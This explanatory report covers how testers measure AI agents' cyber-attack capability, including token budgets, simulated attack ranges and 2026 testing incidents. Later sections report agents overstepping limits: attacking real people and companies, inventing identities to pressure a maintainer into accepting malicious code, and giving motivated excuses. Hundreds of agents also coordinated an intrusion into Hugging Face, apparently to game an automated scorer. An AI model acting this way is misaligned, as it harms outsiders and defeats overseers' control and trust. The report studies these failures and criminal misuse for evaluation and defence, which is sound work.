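In 2026, tests showed that agents' scores kept rising at much larger budgets than most testers had allowed. Testers measure these budgets in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In March, AISI and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for which AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

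Older models gained less from extra tokens because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could use the extra tokens. An average attempt under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, each success costs $200, which many criminals could afford. The cost per success usually falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong.

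In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other fields. They gave six models larger budgets, automatic summaries of the models' earlier work, and almost unlimited chances to submit an answer. The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose from the usual level (or the top of the usual range) to the larger one.

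| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
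| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already allow large token budgets on them. HealthBench scores barely rose even though they started from a tiny budget, so more tokens do not help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

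Feedback explains some of these differences. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points if it was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 if it was not. Agents in the cyber tests found out when they had succeeded. Real attackers often do too, because they can see whether they have gained access. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, AISI suggests that gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. Somebody growing cells in a laboratory may wait days to learn that a step has failed, so the cyber results are a poor guide to biology.

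Tests with a small token budget mainly underestimate what agents can do on the longest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, and that an agent needs millions of tokens to do an hour of human work. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an estimated 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same estimated chance on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate involves some extrapolation.

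Extra tokens can close an elicitation gap or let an agent keep trying. The agent can use them for one long attempt, which gives it time to check its work and repair mistakes, or for many short attempts, which raise the chance that one of them works. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the token budget among separate attempts helped least on tasks where an agent's actions have lasting effects, such as work on a software project. Actions in a network attack also have lasting effects.

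A larger token budget cannot fully make up for a weaker model. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every period. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power needed about 25 times as much computing power in use to reach the same performance.

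### From single tasks to a complete attack

AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview both kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on The Last Ones, the range that Kimi K3 later completed once. This range has about 20 machines in four connected networks, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

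The agent's 73% success rate on expert tasks was not enough to predict its result on the range. If each of the 32 steps had been as hard as an expert task, and the agent had tried each one once, its chance of finishing would have been 0.73 to the power of 32, or about 1 in 24,000. Most of the steps must have been easier than an expert task, or the agent must have recovered from many of its failures.

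If the steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a success rate of about 96% per step to complete the attack 30% of the time. At 93% it would complete the attack 10% of the time, and at 98% about half the time. Small improvements in reliability can therefore make an agent much more likely to complete an attack, even when they hardly change its score on single tasks.

The token budget made a large difference too. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the average number of steps that Mythos Preview completed was still rising at that limit. In July, AISI reported that no model it had tested had finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's standard comparison of single tasks allows 2.5 million. A tester who allowed four times that amount would still have seen no complete attacks, and might have concluded that the models lacked skill.

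McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on the range. Progress leveled off before 100 million tokens for both the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, a later version of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

### Later results on the range

Other models soon also finished The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for the later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table below shows results from the joint assessment of Kimi K3, in which the strongest models finished most of their attempts. All of these tests predate the autumn 2026 releases, such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

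| Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models, summer 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that finishes three of them could have a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the table cannot show whether the later Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported that GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts and beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. The average number of steps is more precise but does not measure how often a model finishes. Kimi K3 averaged only one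 step more than Opus 4.6, yet it finished once and Opus 4.6 never did.

Single-skill tests overstated how capable two other Chinese models were of complete attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on single tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI has only a few ranges and regards the range comparison as weaker evidence than its single-task results. Kimi K3's exploit score understated its capability, so a developer cannot forecast complete attacks just by adding a margin of safety to a skill score.

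Price also matters if an attacker can make many attempts. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek V4-Pro had some chance of finishing, rather than always getting stuck at the same step.

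Irregular says that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or deal with errors they have caused. This is one likely reason why agents stall in *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios. Irregular concludes that tests of individual tasks underestimate the risk, although a tester who overlooked these failures would overestimate it. AISI cautions that a stalled attempt on its ranges does not show whether the agent lacked a hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

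### Hints and unexpected routes

Researchers can find out what an agent lacks by supplying part of it. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentCyberRange*, using a public set of tests that contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more specific hints about the weak points, its success rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

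The hints replaced some of the agent's own searching, so the improvement roughly indicates how much an attacker would gain from a person or program that is good at finding weak points. The agent still failed more than half of the tasks, so it had other limitations too. A developer who saw only the scores without hints would underestimate what this agent could do with a knowledgeable partner.

Some agents also found real flaws that were not on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in the popular program ComfyUI. The people who build a range draw up their own attack tree and can miss branches. A test that gives credit only for the expected route would count some of these discoveries as failures.

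### The Cooling Tower result

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, before reaching the industrial systems. AISI therefore drew no firm conclusion about the model's skill at attacking those systems.

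When a test is a chain of steps like this, the score mostly reflects the first step the agent cannot get past. An attacker might not need the agent to do that step, because a colleague could do the IT work or the attacker might already have access to a machine closer to the equipment. The agent would then need only the skills for the later steps, which the test did not measure because the agent never reached them.

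Testers could measure an agent's skill at the later steps of an attack by starting some attempts after the point where the agent gets stuck. Comparing these with attempts at the complete attack would also show how much the agent would gain from a helper who could do the earlier steps.

The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI, which tested both versions, notes in its follow-up that large jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. A developer who had cited the first result to rule out attacks on industrial systems would have had to withdraw the claim, even though the model's name had not changed.

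### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. They have no active defenders or common defensive software, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that each range has a path to the goal, which a well-run network may not have. AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker has already entered.

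Even fairly inattentive defenders could greatly reduce the success rate of an attack with this many steps. Suppose an agent completes the attack 60% of the time on an undefended range. If each of the 32 steps carried a 2% risk of being noticed and stopped, its success rate would fall to about 30%. With a 5% risk per step, it would fall to about 12%. An agent that tries many things at each step might face an even higher risk of being noticed.

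A complete attack may therefore also require the skill of avoiding notice, which AISI's ranges do not test. Liu and colleagues included defences in some of their networks, such as honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract intruders. The agents triggered honeypots and left other warning signs. This is some reason to doubt that agents that succeed on an undefended range would also succeed against a well-monitored company.

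The ranges also make attacks harder by excluding methods that real attackers use. They contain no employees, so an agent cannot trick someone into opening a file or resetting a password. Each attempt starts inside the network, after the stage where the phishing emails studied by Czybik and colleagues would be most useful. An agent also can't leave a difficult network for an easier one or hire a specialist for a step it can't do.

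Results on a range may therefore overstate an agent's chances against a well-defended company and understate them against a careless one, which the agent could attack by routes the range leaves out. Nobody has measured either error, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The missing routes are the greater concern for a developer who wants to rule out harm, because adding defenders to the range would lower the agent's score but still leave those routes untested.

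Testers have good reason to keep strangers out of their experiments. In the July 2026 testing incident, agents that AISI was evaluating took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Volunteers could play the employees of a simulated company instead, although they may be harder to fool if they expect deception.

Defenders are easier to add to a test than employees for the agent to deceive, and AISI plans to include active monitoring and real-time incident response in future ranges. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that these are much more complex and expensive to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. A developer would therefore have to report which defenders an agent had beaten, as it should already report the token budget.

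Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several leading models to look for configuration errors in a defended test version of AISI's research platform. They found several real problems, including a previously unknown error in the cloud set-up that allowed an attacker to impersonate other users. Unlike the attack paths in AISI's ranges, nobody had planted this error. But AISI's own specialists ran the search, so the result does not show what an outsider's agent could do alone.

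## Incidents in which tested agents took another route

UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, contain no employees to deceive, but in July 2026 an agent found real people on the internet instead. AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one by running seven models on a capture-the-flag task, for a total of 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

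Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they were not separate incidents.

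### The attempt on a software maintainer

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), that agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the target used software from a public code-sharing site and chose a project there without properly checking that it was connected to the target. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

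The agent submitted malicious code to the project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. The maintainer refused, and the agent kept trying until it ran out of tokens, so its score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure.

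AISI had set the agent a technical challenge and never told it to deceive anyone. When its other methods failed, the agent turned to social engineering, a switch that a test of technical skill would not measure. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it thought the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases and that the outcome had depended on people being alert. One refusal does not show that the agent was bad at deception, and the phishing experiments suggest that even a mediocre deceiver will succeed if it can approach enough people.

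AISI then scanned about 40,000 transcripts from its older tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed at the time, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### The conditions of the test

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

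Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited access to the part of the network that the agent needed for the intended solution, which implied that no permitted solution existed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions. The error probably made other violations more likely too, but it can't fully explain them, because in some runs agents targeted outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

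The set-up was fairly realistic for the threat of a criminal using a model without safeguards, since the criminal would also have an open internet connection. It was a poor guide to how often an office worker's agent would do the same thing, because that agent would normally have its safeguards on and would not be trying to break into anything.

### Whether the agent took the people to be real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, the incident would be mostly a mistake about the scope of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

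The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on shortly before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the agent continue in a simulation in which another AI model generated the responses to its actions. They also asked the agent directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

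After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing, so the agent may not have delivered malicious code in every run they counted.

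The agent often gave bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that no human ran the project, although many human programmes use such assistants. It also made the circular argument that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the challenge must have a solution and the other ways in seemed blocked. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work.

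Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. But the result depended on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. These experiments also rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reach decisions.

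Anthropic published its assessment on the same day in October, and the two organisations agree on most points. Both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they compared. Anthropic called its behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic gave the model some credit for trying permitted methods first, but rated the case about as serious as the worst incident in its own testing.

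Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped newer Claude models behave better, but AISI cannot rule out that they simply recognised the test. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models considered this much more often.

Anthropic has some evidence for its view from an earlier assessment, which found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But that experiment measured reasoning, and reducing biased reasoning might not stop attacks. Both explanations could be partly right, and it is impossible to tell from AISI's results how much each contributes.

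### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to get the flag. The agents ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. OpenAI had meant them to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

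Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and obtained passwords and limited internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20.

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

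Hard tasks were a major cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to discuss any given unsolved task as one that a model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, which suggests that persistence mattered as well as difficulty.

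METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents started out searching for the answers, but within hours of making contact they had found a method of producing the correct flag for any task. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

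OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents had broken into another company to get past an obstacle that did not exist. OpenAI says the intrusion did not improve their scores. Nobody could have detected it from the scores, because the agents could have earned the same scores without it.

### Skilled agents and impossible tasks

The models had scored zero on all 198 unsolved tasks before agents working on those tasks helped to break into a real company. This is an imperfect example of a failed rule-out argument, because the zeros are weak evidence about the agents' skill. METR found that many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible as set, because nobody could use the specified flaw to obtain the flag.

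These agents were highly skilled. Much of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. During the incident, agents found and exploited flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. A test of exploit writing would have been a good warning of what they could do, provided the tasks had solutions.

The agents had no legitimate way to complete their tasks, and they used plenty of technical ability on the alternatives, so the incident is not a case of a weak agent making up for a missing skill. It does show that an agent that cannot do its assigned task may still do something much more serious, and that the task score may not reveal it.

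Agents on ExploitGym also switch routes in less alarming ways. The website gmagazine reports that Claude Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags, using the assigned flaw for only 157 of them and finding another way in for the other 69. The total number of flags is therefore 44% higher than the number of successes at the assigned skill. The benchmark's creators had good reason to keep the two counts separate, but the larger one matters more to someone worried about break-ins.

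The most important substitution at Hugging Face was that agents pooled their efforts. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point worked on something that traced back to the coordinator. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to gather information for the others.

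An invented example shows why tests of separate agents can miss this. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into some system on its own. There is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents work separately, the average number that get in is 0.7. If they share what they find, one success gives all 700 access, so the average rises to about 350, although no agent has become better at finding ways in.

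But few attackers could afford to run agents on this scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, some with far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow.

### Ability and inclination

An agent's ability to substitute is what it could achieve by another route if it tried, and its inclination is how often it tries without being asked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed both. In the UK incident, Mythos 5 showed a strong inclination to deceive the maintainer but failed, so the incident is weak evidence of its ability to succeed that way.

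For an agent acting by itself, the chance of harm is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose one agent tries in 60% of runs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, while another tries in 1% of runs and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. Both cause harm in 0.6% of runs. If a criminal orders both to attack and neither refuses, the first causes harm in 1% of runs and the second in 60%. An agent that rarely attempts harm by itself may therefore be the more dangerous one when a criminal directs it.

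To measure inclination directly, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also examined the reasoning in runs where a model stopped short of this.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
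| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work, so it might well have gone further with better tools or an easier target. This makes its zero less reassuring, which a developer couldn't tell from the scores alone. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this difference in reasoning may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6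 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Several of the other figures are uncertain. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often in a longer test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently in a real network. The low rates for the newest Claude models may partly reflect their awareness that they were being tested.

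A model's inclination to compromise systems also depends heavily on how people deploy it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would do this while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The instructions presumably left most of the model's ability intact, and an attacker with full control of a model could remove them.

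Agents in the same situation also behaved differently from one another. Some that came across the plans for attacking Hugging Face refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. About 500 of the 1,200 agents that communicated never joined the attack, but they did not necessarily all refuse, because some of their runs may have ended before it began.

Anthropic had four testing incidents of its own in 2026, in which Claude models got into outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI, by contrast, had provided access on purpose. In each of Anthropic's cases, the agents worked alone, and the company found no attempts to hide what they had done.

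In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned route that worked. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used a password from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that reading. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that a system was real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task.

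The other models responded better to the facts. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic (2026) describes a comparable case from outside testing. After a volunteer software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. This is a single anecdote, but the agent responded to a technical rejection by pressuring a person, much as Mythos 5 did.

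How inclined a model seems to take a harmful route can depend heavily on the test. When Anthropic recreated a challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with 60% in AISI's simulations. For Mythos 5.1, the rates were about 30% in Anthropic's test and 0.3% in AISI's. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the figures don't contradict each other. But a developer who quoted only AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 would make the model seem about a hundred times less inclined to cause harm than Anthropic's figure suggests.

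## Criminal campaigns by people with limited skill

A criminal who directs an AI model has already decided to cause harm, so the model's own inclination to cause harm matters less than what the two can achieve together. Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help, using volunteers and harmless tasks. Security companies also publish case reports on real campaigns, in which the attackers had their own motives and could choose their own methods.

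### What a case report can show

A case report can show that a route worked at least once. That is enough to refute a claim that some harm requires a certain skill, if neither the person nor the model had that skill. It cannot show how often the route works, because nobody counts the people who tried it and failed. It also cannot show what would have happened without AI, because a crime has no control group like those in RAND's trial with novices.

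The published cases are a biased sample. Investigators find careless attackers more easily than careful ones. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, discovered the campaign described below because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it would miss an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

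The companies have interests that could bias their reports. AWS ends its report by recommending its own security products. Anthropic benefits from looking vigilant, and a dramatic account of what Claude did for a criminal also advertises Claude's abilities. But Anthropic has reason to play down any harm it failed to prevent. The counts in these reports are probably more reliable than their characterizations of the campaigns.

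### Six hundred firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls' owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

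In several organisations' networks, the attacker then broke into the system that manages everyone's accounts and copied complete password databases. They also targeted backups. AWS considers this a possible preparation for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), but does not report that any ransomware followed.

AWS rated the attacker's technical skill as low to medium. The attacker made up for some of the missing skill by using at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software. AWS thought that so much custom software would normally indicate a well-funded development team. The evidence for AI's role is unusually direct because investigators had the AI-written plans as well as the code.

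The AI's contribution is harder to determine. Criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before language models existed, so AI may have contributed less to the 600 logins than to the work that followed. AWS, an experienced investigator, believes that an operation of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. AWS does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried, and the 600 devices belonged to fewer than 600 victims because some organisations owned several.

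The attacker's notes record repeated failures to exploit known flaws in other software, often because the owner had installed the patch or the flaw did not affect that version. The notes also describe the most important systems in one organisation the attacker had already entered as "well-protected". According to AWS, the AI services produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan or repair an exploit that failed. After such failures, the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

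### Any target or one particular target

In this campaign, the firewall attacker made up for limited technical skill by attacking many targets and choosing freely among them. This worked very well for an any-target outcome, in which the attacker counts every victim as a success, as a criminal seeking ransom money might. It worked badly for a fixed-target outcome, which requires a particular victim.

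An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying many targets, but only if many targets are acceptable. If one firewall in a hundred accepts a common password, an attacker who tries 60,000 firewalls will get into about 600. An attacker who needs one particular firewall has a 1% chance, and trying the same passwords again won't raise it because the result will be the same.

An accurate test of exploit skill would have predicted this attacker's failures against patched systems quite well, but not the 600 logins. A developer who relied on the test might have been right to rule out a break-in at one well-run bank, but would have been wrong to rule out break-ins at hundreds of careless organisations.

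Some of Anthropic's 2026 cases include the number of targets, which makes it easier to see the difference between needing any of several targets and needing a specific one. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The list was limited, but the activist did not need to get into any particular organisation on it. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal had already stolen valuable access keys from one AI company, but tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model and failed every time. Anthropic owned that model and wrote the report, so it had an interest in reporting that the attempts failed.

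The activist's campaign also suggests that the firewall attacker's limits may not be permanent. With Claude's help, the activist developed and debugged an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and used it to get into at least four websites in the spring of 2026. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious attackers, though this activist may have been a better programmer than the firewall attacker.

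A fixed target is also only as safe as the companies it relies on. In another of these cases, a criminal broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Some of those customers may have had excellent defences, but these would not have helped. An attacker who wants to reach one particular customer still has a choice of targets, because they can look for its weakest supplier.

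### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Two earlier campaigns show how people and a model divided the work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to release it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. Both the criminal and the group used Claude Code.

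| | Extortion | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | At least 17 organisations, found largely by opportunity | About 30 chosen organisations, of which a handful suffered confirmed breaches |
| What people did | Supplied preferred methods and a cover story, and directed the work | Chose the targets, built the surrounding software and approved each major step |
| What Claude did | Searched for ways in, helped to break in, sorted stolen data, suggested ransom amounts and wrote the demands | 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, from finding flaws to sorting stolen data |

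The extortionist is a doubtful example of an unskilled attacker. Their standing instructions to Claude contained detailed attack methods, which suggests that they already knew a good deal. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described a "sophisticated actor" who could now do alone what had once taken a team. In the same interview, which OODA Loop quotes, Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Yet in November, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in that operation. These descriptions can both be true if Claude worked on every stage under a person's direction, but Klein's "end-to-end" suggests that the person needed to know much less.

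The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid, so the confirmed harm is the theft of the data.

The espionage group was well funded and professionally organised, so AI mainly saved its experts time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The group mostly used freely available security tools and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude, much as Singer and colleagues did with Incalmo. In November, Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could potentially run such attacks too. Its 2026 report describes criminals using public software that provides much of the same scaffold.

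Claude also made mistakes that the group had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors probably matter less for break-ins than for spying, because anyone can test a password, but it takes knowledge of the subject to recognise that a supposedly secret document is worthless.

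Anthropic's August report contains two better examples of people without the usual skill. One is a criminal based in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but seemed unable to write or repair its more difficult parts without Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how many sales or victims there were, so the case shows that an unskilled person could make and market ransomware, but it doesn't show that the ransomware did much damage.

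The other example involved North Koreans who took remote programming jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to write basic code or professional messages by themselves, yet they passed interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding a job. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, and Anthropic thinks this limited how many it could send. If so, AI provided a way around that limit.

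In both cases, Anthropic inferred the lack of skill from what people asked Claude to do. Heavy use alone would be poor evidence, because competent programmers also give routine work to AI. But the North Koreans' questions were often so elementary that the people who asked them were probably incompetent. Their more capable colleagues may have asked Claude for less and gone unnoticed.

### Skill among banned accounts

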